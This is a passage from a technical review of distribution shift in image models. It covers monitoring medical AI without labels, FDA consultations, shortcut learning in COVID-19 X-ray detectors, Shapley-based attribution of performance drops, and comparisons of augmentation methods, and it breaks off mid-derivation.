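A patch with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.8 to the average and one with 0.53 contributes 0.06, so the index falls as the model's probabilities get closer to 0.5. At the fourth hospital it fell by 0.05 to 0.06 in every batch, and at the fifth it rose by 0.09 to 0.12. A version based on entropy gave the same pattern.

Guan and Zhou conclude that confidence tracks performance closely. It did at these two hospitals, but the 40 batches are not independent tests. The 20 batches from the fourth hospital total 100,000 patches drawn from a pool of 34,904, so they overlap heavily and should give similar results. The evidence covers one model at two sites, with tumour in half the patches at each.

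Confidence can also rise while a model gets worse. In the invented example in the section on measurement, every score at the new hospital was 30 points lower and sensitivity fell from 80% to 20%. Dividing the scores by 100 and measuring confidence from the operating threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.5 gives an index of 0.39 at the training hospital and 0.69 at the new one. The index rises because nearly everybody at the new hospital scores well below the threshold. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) warn in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* that even leading segmentation networks can outline tumours confidently and wrongly on unfamiliar CT scans.

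A simpler check, comparing how often the model flags patients at each hospital, would have caught the failure in the invented example. The model flagged four patients in ten at the training hospital and one in ten at the new one. Guan and colleagues list the frequency of each prediction, along with confidence and entropy, among the outputs worth monitoring. In Scotland, the effect of the mammography software upgrade was obvious from the share of women the AI would have recalled. A change in disease prevalence can also change how often a model flags patients, so a shift in this rate still needs an explanation.

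These signals describe whole batches, but a clinician may want a warning about one scan. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses Mahalanobis distance to give such warnings for models that hospitals already run. In one test, the two scans with poor results showed a stent and ascites (fluid in the abdomen), neither of which appeared in the training data. A warning on such a scan could stop a busy doctor from accepting a bad outline from the model.

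### Predicting the size of a drop

In *Distance Metrics Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance of AI Oncology Models for Clinical Deployment*, Ahmed, Lu and Kalpathy-Cramer report a much closer link between distance and performance. They used 108,230 mammograms from four types of scanner and trained each network on images from one type to classify breast density. They compared the networks' performance on the different scanners with the distance between the scanners' average embeddings. The average correlation between transport distance and performance was −0.977, meaning that performance fell almost linearly as distance increased.

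They also tested an estimate based on confidence. In the usual version of this method, a developer sets a confidence level so that the share of home images above it equals the model's accuracy at home. If accuracy at home is 85%, 85% of home images exceed the level. If only 70% of images from the new site exceed it, the estimated accuracy there is 70%. This estimate had an average correlation of 0.962 with performance.

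With four scanners, however, the correlation for each network is calculated from only about four points. Two unrelated quantities measured at four points have a correlation above 0.9 or below -0.9 about one time in ten. Ahmed and colleagues got consistent results with different networks and repeated runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but all the runs used the same four scanners.

They propose plotting performance against distance for known scanners and reading off the expected performance on a new one. This seems reasonable for a similar mammography machine, but it may be unreliable for a larger change, because two hospitals in the pathology results had very different outcomes at similar transport distances. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since Ahmed and colleagues measured distance from their networks' training images, which Guan and Zhou couldn't do.

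### What an alarm establishes

An alarm based on distance shows that the images have changed, but not whether performance has dropped or by how much. A statistical test on thousands of images will also detect differences too small to matter, so the alarm threshold should be based on the variation between batches at the home site, as in the pathology study. A fall in confidence is better evidence of a performance drop, but the support for this comes from only two hospitals, which is little reason to trust it elsewhere.

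The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that the model still performs well. Concept shift, such as a different grading scale at the new hospital, can make the model's predictions wrong without changing the images or the predictions themselves. A failure in a small group of patients may also barely change the average.

The best response to an alarm is to label a sample quickly. With 100 confirmed cases of the disease, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large drop and decide whether to keep using the model during the investigation.

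### What the FDA has asked for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked for comment on this kind of monitoring but hasn't finished its guidance. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that manufacturers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict performance in a changing clinic. The agency asked which measures people use after deployment, how they detect changes in inputs and outputs, what triggers a closer assessment and how they respond to a decline. It was most interested in methods already working at scale in clinics. The request was for discussion only and set no expectations.

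In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. In October 2026, the final version was still on the agency's list of priorities for the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

An FDA discussion paper of August 2026 covers medical devices that depend on generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers might also need to monitor the foundation model underneath their product, and stresses that the FDA paper isn't draft guidance.

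That trade would rely heavily on monitoring, and monitoring without labels isn't yet reliable enough for that. Until there are firm rules, a hospital can write its own into the purchase contract. For example, the contract could require the vendor to announce every model update, record the output for every image and pay for a labelled sample each year.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Once labels confirm a drop, one possible cause to check is a shortcut, a rule built on spurious features. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the examples of pen marks beside skin lesions and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Drains treat collapsed lungs, so a model that relies on them finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. In experiments on two public X-ray collections, performance fell when the researchers left out images with drains.

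DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 almost perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues built a dataset the same way. Its 408 positive X-rays came from a collection mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and its 112,120 negative X-rays came from the NIH Clinical Center, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the disease. A second dataset looked safer because its positive and negative X-rays both came from the Valencia region of Spain.

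| Trained on | In-domain AUC | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific figures and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

A 2021 article from the Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, says that accuracy halved. More precisely, the AUC's margin over guessing roughly halved, from 0.49 to 0.26 in the first row.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models had the same drop. The networks also had it when tested with a stricter definition of the disease, which counted an X-ray from Valencia as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The drop was therefore not explained by a difference in what the label meant.

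To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on the output. The maps highlighted the lungs, but also the letters marking left and right, the corners of the image and the diaphragm. Such maps only suggest a cause, so the researchers edited the X-rays to test it. When they moved the letter marker from a positive X-ray to a negative one, the model's log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to 50%. They also replaced random patches of the same size, and only four of 1,000 raised the output more.

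Moving the shoulders in another negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive images, raised the predicted probability that the X-ray was positive from about one in 80,000 to just under 1%. This is a large increase, but the patient would still get a negative result. The edits show that these features can change the output for individual X-rays, but not how much of the AUC of 0.992 depended on each feature.

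External validation can also fail to expose a shortcut. Networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the beam had passed from front to back, with an AUC of about 0.95 or higher even on the other dataset. If COVID-19 patients were more often men at both hospitals, a model that partly relied on sex would keep some of its score at the new one even if it was no better at detecting disease in the lungs. For other shortcuts, the correlation reverses between datasets. In Valencia, front-to-back X-rays made up 58% of the positive collection and 5% of the negative one, but in the first dataset they made up 26% and 40%. A model that learned in Valencia to associate these X-rays with COVID-19 would therefore have learned the wrong association for the first dataset.

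DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these detectors was probably rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Tests that change one thing

Moving a letter marker is informative because the rest of the X-ray stays the same. The same principle works for backgrounds, scanners and labels.

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects from nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle, out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The rough edges left by cutting and pasting could alone confuse a network, so the researchers made two edited versions of each picture, one with a background from another picture of the same class, such as a dog on another dog's lawn, and one with a background from a random class.

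The most accurate ImageNet-trained network in their comparison correctly classified 96.8% of the original pictures, 85.4% of those with a same-class background and 77.6% of those with a random background. Only 7.8 of the 19.2 points lost came from the background no longer matching the class, and the other 11.4 came from the editing or from losing the object's own surroundings. Without the same-class version, a tester would have attributed the whole drop to the mismatched background.

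The gap between the two edited versions was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on pictures from the nine classes. These networks date from 2020, and the more accurate ones tended to depend less on the background, so current models may have smaller gaps. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) uses plain black, plain white and random noise as neutral backgrounds. Using all three is sensible because any one of them could be unfamiliar enough to cause errors.

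A security company could run this test on its own footage by pasting people from its old cameras onto empty frames from a new camera and, as a control, onto empty frames from a different old camera. If accuracy fell only on the new camera's frames, the background would be at least part of the cause. If accuracy fell on neither set of frames, the company could look next at the light, the viewpoint or the camera itself.

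Training a classifier to predict the domain from the image helps to locate differences between sites. If the classifier can still predict the hospital after an engineer has masked the markers and standardised the brightness, the images must differ in some other way. But a diagnostic model is unlikely to use that difference unless the hospital also predicts the label, as it did in the pneumonia study.

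To test whether the scanner caused the drop, a laboratory can scan the same slides on the old and new devices. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is right on 88 of 100 slides from the old scanner and 80 from the new one. If the slides came from two separate groups of patients, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. With the same slides, the laboratory can count how many the model gets right on only one scanner. If it gets nine right only on the old scanner and one right only on the new scanner, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 50.

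A screening service can test a change in X-ray software without imaging anyone twice. Before an upgrade, it could save the unprocessed files of a few hundred mammograms, process them with both versions, and compare the model's scores. With this test, the Scottish service would have known how the upgrade changed the model's scores before any woman's result was affected.

To test the labels, one team can relabel a mixed sample of images from both sites without knowing which site each image came from. If a drop of 12 points under the original labels shrinks to 5 under the team's labels, for example, the other 7 points come from differences in labelling. A sample of only the model's apparent errors would be biased, because relabelling could only improve its score. Labelling can matter a great deal, as it did for the veterans' X-rays.

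### Dividing a drop between scanner and annotator

Sometimes several causes have changed together, and nobody can rescan or relabel anything. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) estimates each cause's contribution from existing data. It studies models that outline brain lesions caused by multiple sclerosis on MRI scans.

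Their causal model has two steps. A scanner produces the image $X$, and then an annotator looks at the image and draws the outline $Y$. In simplified notation,

$$P(X,Y) = \underbrace{P(X)}_{\text{acquisition}}\;\underbrace{P(Y \mid X)}_{\text{annotation}}.$$

Acquisition can change without annotation, and vice versa. $\Delta_{\text{acq}}$ is the drop if only acquisition changed, $\Delta_{\text{ann}}$ is the drop if only annotation changed, and $\Delta_{\text{both}}$ is the full drop. $\Delta_{\text{acq}} + \Delta_{\text{ann}}$ may not equal $\Delta_{\text{both}}$, because a blurry scan may lower performance more when the annotator also marks smaller lesions.

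*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide the total by averaging over the order of the changes. Acquisition can change first, which contributes $\Delta_{\text{acq}}$, or second, which contributes $\Delta_{\text{both}} - \Delta_{\text{ann}}$. Its share is the average of the two:

$$\phi_{\text{acq}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Delta_{\text{acq}} + (\Delta_{\text{both}} - \Delta_{\text{ann}})\right].$$

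Suppose a model drops by 8 points with only the new scanner, 2 with only the new annotator and 12 with both. The new scanner adds 8 points to the drop on its own and 10 when the annotator is already new, so acquisition gets the average, $\tfrac{1}{2}(8 + 10) = 9$ points. Annotation likewise gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 4) = 3$. The shares always add up to the full drop.

No hospital has a dataset with the new scanner and the old annotators. Gordaliza and colleagues approximate one by reweighting the old data. They train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If it gives an old image an 80% chance of being new, and both sets are the same size, that image gets a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$ in the average score. They train a similar classifier on both the images and the outlines to get the weights for annotation.

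They tested this on 53 patients from four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. They measured performance by the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas. In one experiment they trained a network on one annotator's outlines and tested it on another's. In the other, they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth. The table gives the average loss in Dice points, with the spread in brackets.

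| What changed | Due to annotation | Due to acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator | 7.4 (8.9) | 1.6 (7.1) |
| The imaging centre | 2.6 (5.8) | 6.5 (9.1) |

Annotation accounts for about 80% of the average performance loss between annotators, and acquisition for about 70% of the loss between centres. This fits the design of the experiments, each of which mainly changed one factor. But the spreads are larger than the averages, so the split for any single pair of annotators could be quite different.

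The 1.6 points in the first row are also a clue to the method's error. If two annotators outlined the same scans, the method should attribute none of the drop to acquisition. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have covered different cases or changed their habits over time, but the estimates could also be off by a point or two. The researchers haven't yet checked the method on simulated data with a known answer. The method also doesn't estimate the effect of differences between the patients separately, so it may attribute some of that effect to acquisition.

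Reweighting requires some old images that resemble the new ones. On Camelyon17, where a simple classifier easily recognised new hospitals, most old patches would get a weight near zero and the estimate would depend on only a few. The method is therefore least reliable after the largest shifts. Rescanning or relabelling even 50 samples, where possible, would give more convincing evidence.

### From finding to response

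| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The AUC holds on local cases, but sensitivity or specificity has moved | Recalibrate the threshold on local labelled cases |
| The drop shrinks when one team labels images from both sites | Correct the labels and agree on one protocol |
| The same sample scores differently on two devices or software versions | Change the acquisition, for example by restoring the old settings |
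| A model trained on local images does clearly better | Collect local data and retrain |
| Swapping a background, marker or colour changes the answer | Augment the training images by varying that feature |

Recalibration usually takes the least work, so it makes sense to check the first row first. Guan and colleagues describe a study outside imaging in which seven models of kidney injury kept ranking patients well for nine years while their predicted risks drifted from the real ones. New thresholds could have corrected much of that drift without retraining.

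A site can match several rows at once. If a scanner lowers every score and also blurs small lesions, a new threshold will recover only part of the loss. When all the positive cases come from one source, as in the COVID-19 datasets, augmentation that varies the letter markers removes one shortcut but leaves others, such as the image borders, the patient's position and any that nobody has noticed. It is safer to collect positive and negative cases from the same hospitals.

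## What generic augmentations gain and lose under shift

Developers often don't know which feature will differ at the next site, so they use generic augmentations. Researchers designed most of these to raise in-domain accuracy. On data from new cameras and hospitals, their effect ranges from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 10.

### What each augmentation does

| Augmentation | Change to the image | Label |
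|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | Random operations from a fixed list, such as rotating, shearing, brightening or sharpening | Unchanged |
| Cutout | A square blanked out | Unchanged |
| MixUp | Two images blended pixel by pixel | Blended in the same proportion |
| CutMix | A rectangle from one image pasted over another | Blended by area |
| AugMix | Several short chains of simple operations, blended with one another and with the original | Unchanged |
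| Style transfer | Colours and textures taken from another picture, often a painting | Unchanged |

RandAugment is equally likely to apply any operation on its list. According to *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations* (Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues, 2023), developers tune only how many operations each image gets and how strong they are.

MixUp takes two training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, draws a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and trains the network on

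$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.7 and only the first patch contains tumour, mixup produces a blend of the two patches with the label 0.7. CutMix lowers a tumour patch's label to 0.9 when it pastes a rectangle of healthy tissue over 10% of the patch. On Camelyon17, the correct label depends only on the central 32 by 32 pixels, so a rectangle in a corner doesn't change it, but CutMix still lowers the training label.

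A common style-transfer method, AdaIN, runs the training image $c$ and the style image $s$ through a network. It then gives each channel of the training image's features, $f_c$, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the same channel in the style image:

$$f' = \sigma_s\,\frac{f_c - \mu_c}{\sigma_c} + \mu_s.$$

A second network turns the new features back into an image. The formula doesn't change where in the image a feature is strong or weak, so a street keeps its layout but takes on the painting's colours and brushwork.

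### New cameras and a new hospital

Gao and colleagues tested four generic augmentations on iWildCam and three of them on Camelyon17. The table gives macro F1 for iWildCam, averaged over 5 training runs, and accuracy for Camelyon17, averaged over 20, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training | iWildCam, in-domain | iWildCam, new cameras | Camelyon17, in-domain | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
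| Unaugmented | 46.5 (0.4) | 30.2 (0.3) | 89.3 (2.0) | 65.2 (2.6) |
| RandAugment | 48.9 (0.2) | 33.3 (0.2) | 94.9 (1.0) | 75.3 (1.7) |
| Cutout | 47.9 (0.7) | 32.6 (0.4) | – | – |
| MixUp | 45.5 (0.6) | 28.9 (0.3) | 86.9 (2.2) | 69.4 (2.1) |
| CutMix | 45.2 (0.7) | 28.4 (0.5) | 84.7 (2.6) | 60.9 (2.2) |

RandAugment helped on both datasets. MixUp lost 1.3 points at new cameras but gained 4.2 at the new hospital. The loss is about three times its standard error, but the gain is only 1.3 times its own, so the gain could be due to chance. CutMix's 4.3-point loss at the new hospital could also be due to chance.

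RandAugment also raised the in-domain score on iWildCam, so the performance drop shrank only from 16.3 to 15.6 points. Gao and colleagues found that generic augmentations moved models along the line that relates in-domain and out-of-domain scores on this dataset, which means they added no effective robustness. An ecologist with new cameras would still prefer the model trained with RandAugment, because it scores 3.1 points higher out of domain.

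Gao and colleagues also tested four kinds of domain-invariant training. LISA applies MixUp or CutMix to images of the same class from different domains. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from the features, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail; CDAN is a version that also takes the class into account. DeepCORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains. IRM learns features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain.

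| Training | iWildCam, in-domain | iWildCam, new cameras | Camelyon17, in-domain | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 45.4 (0.7) | 29.6 (0.4) | 91.0 (1.6) | 73.6 (1.4) |
| CDAN (iWildCam) or DANN (Camelyon17) | 41.2 (0.6) | 28.6 (0.2) | 86.1 (2.1) | 64.5 (1.9) |
| DeepCORAL | 42.4 (1.2) | 30.3 (0.6) | 92.3 (1.1) | 62.3 (3.0) |
| IRM | 39.4 (0.4) | 27.8 (0.1) | 88.0 (2.3) | 62.4 (3.1) |

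Only LISA on Camelyon17 clearly beat unaugmented training at a new site. DeepCORAL cut the drop on iWildCam from 16.3 to 12.1 points because it lowered the score at familiar cameras, while the score at new cameras stayed the same.

Gao and colleagues gave each method ten tuning runs and chose the settings using images from domains outside the training set. They tried each setting only once before the final runs, so the standard errors include random variation in training but not in tuning. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

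### Nineteen methods on six datasets

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods. Besides Camelyon17 and iWildCam, they used four datasets of simple shapes and objects in which they could control how often each combination of attributes occurred. They tested spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift, the three patterns described at the start.

No method was best throughout. The most consistent method under spurious correlation was CycleGAN, a network that learns to redraw an image with a different attribute, such as another hospital's staining. Under low-data drift, it was pretraining on ImageNet. Under unseen data shift, pretraining and the standard ImageNet augmentation, based on random crops and flips, ranked highest overall.

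These overall rankings depend heavily on the four simple datasets. Under unseen data shift, pretraining did best on those four, but augmentation or DANN did best on Camelyon17, and a different architecture did best on iWildCam. DANN's good result on Camelyon17 also conflicts with Gao and colleagues' experiments, where it scored slightly below unaugmented training at the same hospital. The two teams used different networks and tuning, which is apparently enough to change whether a method looks worth using.

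RandAugment, AugMix and AutoAugment (which searches for a good combination of operations) had more variable results than the standard ImageNet augmentation. To find out why, Wiles and colleagues tested RandAugment's operations one at a time. Inverting the colours helped on two of the simple datasets but hurt performance on the other two and on iWildCam. Changing the colour helped on most datasets but hurt performance on Camelyon17. Wiles and colleagues describe colour jitter (random colour changes) as essential on two simple datasets, Shapes3D and MPI3D.

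The harm from colour changes on Camelyon17 is surprising, because stain colour differs between its hospitals and RandAugment, which includes colour changes, gained 10 points there in Gao and colleagues' tests. RandAugment's other operations may have outweighed the harm. Wiles and colleagues plotted each operation's score relative to a mean, so an operation that did poorly in their plot wasn't necessarily worse than no augmentation.

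RandAugment and similar methods did poorly when Wiles and colleagues shrank the training sets, although augmentation is meant to make up for scarce data. Pretraining and CycleGAN kept their advantage. Results also depended on the task. On a dataset of coloured shapes, most methods differed in how well they recognised shapes in unseen colours, but all named the colours of unseen shapes almost perfectly.

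### The dispute over ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) cast doubt on a decade of training algorithms designed for new domains. It compared eight of these algorithms with ordinary training on seven datasets, trying 20 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm for each test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times, including the hyperparameter search, so their standard errors include variation due to tuning. Across 45,900 trained networks, no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

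Wiles and colleagues found that pretraining and augmentation gave large gains over the baseline in many of their tests, and they present this as contradicting Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. But the two studies used different baselines. On every dataset except two of handwritten digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz started from a pretrained network and applied random crops, flips, colour changes and greyscaling in every run, including those for ordinary training. Their baseline therefore already included the two methods that Wiles and colleagues found most useful.

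The two studies mostly agree about the special algorithms. Wiles and colleagues found that domain-invariant training was rarely much better than augmentation with simple operations. The only augmentation that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared with ordinary training was a form of MixUp that blends images from different domains, so their result is no evidence against augmentation.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) found that the gains from augmentation depended on the kind of shift. They took networks trained on ImageNet photographs and tested them on paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of the same objects.

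| Training | Error on photographs | Error on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Random speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| Ordinary, larger network | 6.8% | 58.7% |

DeepAugment, the paper's own method, passes each image through an image-processing network whose weights and signals are randomly altered. A larger network with ordinary training did about as well as AugMix or style transfer alone.

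In another test, Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from Google Street View pictures of shopfronts in North America. On pictures from France, the error rate roughly doubled whichever augmentation they used. French shops have different architecture and shopfront designs, which none of the augmentations could reproduce. Switching from the new Street View camera to the old one had little effect. A change of camera doesn't always cause a large drop in accuracy, and when it doesn't, augmentation can't recover much.

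### Stronger transformations

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues argue that training for new domains requires stronger transformations than training for in-domain tests. Their baseline already included pretraining, random crops, flips and slight colour changes. They compared it with RandAugment and with TrivialAugment, which applies one random operation to each image at a random strength. They widened TrivialAugment's range of strengths beyond its usual limits.

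Some of the resulting images are unrecognisable, so they added a rule for rejecting extreme copies. One version uses two copies of the classifier: the current one, $f_\theta$, and a slower-changing one, $f_{\tilde\theta}$, whose weights are a moving average of the current one's. An altered image $\tilde{x}$ with label $y$ gets the score

$$R(\tilde{x}) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), y) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(f_{\tilde\theta}(\tilde{x}), y),$$

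where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The score is high for images that are hard for the current classifier but still recognisable to the averaged one. Training uses the strongly altered copy if it scores at least as high as the mildly altered copy.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the mild copy's losses are 0.3 and 0.2, giving it a score of 0.05. A strong copy with losses of 1.5 and 0.9 scores 0.3, so training uses it. An extreme copy with losses of 3 and 3.5 scores −0.25, so training uses the mild copy instead.

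The table gives out-of-domain accuracy averaged over five datasets and separately for two of them. TerraIncognita contains camera-trap pictures from four locations, and DomainNet is by far the largest of the five.

| Training | Average | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.2 | 47.8 | 44.0 |
| RandAugment | 64.3 | 44.7 | 44.0 |
| TrivialAugment, wider range | 65.0 | 48.3 | 43.7 |
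| Wider range with rejection | 65.2 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| Wider range with rejection and averaged weights | 67.0 | 51.1 | 46.4 |

The wider range gained 0.8 points and rejection another 0.2, with no gain on DomainNet. Most of the final improvement came from using the averaged classifier as the final model, which isn't augmentation. The comparison doesn't include an averaged classifier trained with only mild augmentation, so it's unclear how much the stronger transformations contribute to the 67.0.

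MixStyle came out slightly ahead in Bangladesh in a single run of the children's X-ray study, but it averaged 60.3 on these five datasets, almost 4 points below the baseline.

Much of the disagreement between the five studies comes from what each one counts as its starting point.

| Study | Already in the baseline | What the study added | Effect in new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Pretraining, crops, flips, colour changes | Eight special algorithms | At most 1 point better on average |
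| Aminbeidokhti and colleagues | Pretraining, crops, flips, slight colour changes | Stronger transformations, with and without rejection | 0.1 to 1 point better on average |
| Gao and colleagues | Pretraining on iWildCam only | Generic augmentations | From 4.3 points worse to 10.1 better |
| Wiles and colleagues | Neither pretraining nor augmentation | Both, among 19 methods | Large gains in many cases, losses in others |
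| Hendrycks and colleagues | Training on ImageNet photographs | AugMix, style transfer, DeepAugment | 5 to 11 points better on renditions, little help in France |

Generic augmentations seem to have diminishing returns. A model trained without augmentation may gain a lot from them, while one that already has pretraining and mild augmentation gains about a point on average. The baseline probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the datasets also vary between studies. Averaging over very different shifts hides large gains and losses.

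On camera-trap images, RandAugment raised the score by 3.1 points on iWildCam but lowered it by 3.1 on TerraIncognita. Differences in setup may contribute, since the iWildCam baseline had no augmentation and 243 training cameras, while the TerraIncognita baseline had mild augmentation and three training locations. Chance may also play a part, because Aminbeidokhti and colleagues ran RandAugment three times and took the baseline score from earlier work.

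On TerraIncognita, RandAugment scored higher than the wider TrivialAugment at familiar locations (91.2% vs. 89.7%) but 3.6 points lower at new ones. Choosing between them by in-domain score would therefore have meant choosing the one that did worse at new locations.

### Style transfer for driving

Autonomous-driving researchers often train models on computer-game images and test them on real roads, which is a large change of style. In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) trained segmentation networks on scenes from Grand Theft Auto V and tested them on real street images from BDD100K, Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas. They applied AdaIN style transfer to the game scenes and measured mean IoU.

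Earlier work had used few styles. Peng and colleagues' 2021 GTR method, for example, used 15 paintings, and they suggested that the complexity of a painting's texture matters. Eisenhardt and colleagues found that style transfer with 15 paintings helped, but that ordinary random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue did about as well with much less work. Making three versions of each scene from the same 15 paintings was better. Making only one version but drawing from 10,000 paintings was better still, raising the average IoU of a small network from 23.1% to 32.5%.

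With that many paintings, texture complexity made no noticeable difference. Networks trained with simple, medium and complex paintings scored 32.1%, 32.2% and 32.2%, which differ by less than the spread between runs. Complexity may still matter with 15 paintings, because a few unsuitable ones make up a large share of the set.

Paintings also worked better than styles taken from the game or from the real street images used for testing. Eisenhardt and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of paintings. The result may not hold for other tasks, since restyling pictures to look as if they came from the new camera network helped a great deal in one of the re-identification tests.

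The final recipe uses several versions of each scene, keeps 20% of the training images unpainted and adds the random colour changes. It raised the small network's score to 34.4%. With a larger network, ResNet-50, it scored 39.5%, compared with 35.2% for GTR. With the still larger ResNet-101, its lead shrank to 0.6 points (41.4% against 40.8%). More complicated methods reached up to 47.5% with ResNet-101. All of these scores are low for practical use and far below what HRNet reached on Cityscapes after training on real images.

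Eisenhardt and colleagues also tried a vision transformer, DeiT-S16, with these results:

| Training | BDD100K | Cityscapes | Mapillary Vistas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game images only | 33.7 | 33.0 | 38.6 |
| With random colour changes | 32.9 | 38.7 | 37.8 |
| With the full recipe | 39.5 | 38.2 | 42.3 |

The random colour changes improved results on Cityscapes, where they beat the full recipe by half a point. They lowered results by less than a point on the other two datasets, although all three show real streets. These losses could be noise, because the table doesn't report the variation between runs.

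Real streets differ from the game in much more than weather or camera model, so these gains don't predict how style transfer would affect a model moved from one real city to another. The gains that Michaelis and colleagues got from stylized copies of real driving images are more relevant to that case.

The gains also vary widely between classes. With ResNet-50, the full recipe raised the IoU for roads by 36 points and for buildings by 27, but for traffic lights by only 3, and the IoU for trains fell slightly. Eisenhardt and colleagues warn that style transfer can spoil small objects and make classes that differ mainly in texture impossible to tell apart. A carmaker should therefore check the scores for traffic lights, signs and people separately before adopting the recipe.

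## Why the same augmentation helps under one shift and fails under another

RandAugment raised accuracy by 10 points at the new hospital in Camelyon17 and lowered it by 3 at the new camera-trap locations in TerraIncognita. Gao and colleagues offer the most developed explanation of such differences. They sort an image's features by whether each one predicts the label and whether it varies between domains.

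### Four kinds of feature

| | Similar in every domain | Varies between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the label in all domains | Object features, $x_{\text{obj}}$, such as the animal's shape | Robust domain-dependent features, $x_{\text{d:robust}}$, such as habitat |
| Doesn't | Noise features, $x_{\text{noise}}$, such as the way the animal faces | Spurious features, $x_{\text{d:spu}}$, such as two trees in the background or three |

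Habitat is worth keeping in augmented camera-trap images because many of the animals are blurred, dark or half hidden, and the background helps identify them. For example, iWildCam has cameras in dry Kenyan savanna and in Guatemalan forest, and a grey shape photographed in Guatemala is very unlikely to be an elephant. In Camelyon17, stain colour is a spurious cue, but tissue features associated with cancer stage remain predictive even though they vary between hospitals.

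| Augmentation | Randomizes | Keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | $x_{\text{noise}}$ | Everything else |
| Domain-invariant | $x_{\text{d:robust}}$ and $x_{\text{d:spu}}$ | $x_{\text{obj}}$ and $x_{\text{noise}}$ |
| Targeted | $x_{\text{d:spu}}$ | Everything else |

Mirroring is a generic augmentation because it doesn't change the features that vary between domains. For example, a mirrored photograph of an antelope still shows the same three trees. RandAugment is harder to classify because its colour operations do change features that vary between hospitals.

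### Many images from few domains

Suppose half of all hospitals treat mostly late-stage patients, and knowing which ones do helps to predict the label. Suppose half of all hospitals also have an unrelated trait, such as a pinker stain. Across three training hospitals, this trait has a $2 \times (1/2)^3$, or 25%, chance of matching the late-stage pattern perfectly or being its exact opposite. If the hospitals differ in 20 such traits, about five will seem to predict perfectly which hospitals treat mostly late-stage patients.

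A million more slides from the same three hospitals would show the same patterns, because the patterns are real there. Adding hospitals would make such patterns less likely, and with 20 hospitals the probability for each trait falls to about one in 500,000.

### The linear model

Gao and colleagues put this argument into a linear regression, where the label $y$ is a number. Each domain has robust traits $\mu_{\text{robust}}$ and spurious traits $\mu_{\text{spu}}$, all from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. An image shows its domain's traits with some noise of variance $\sigma^2$:

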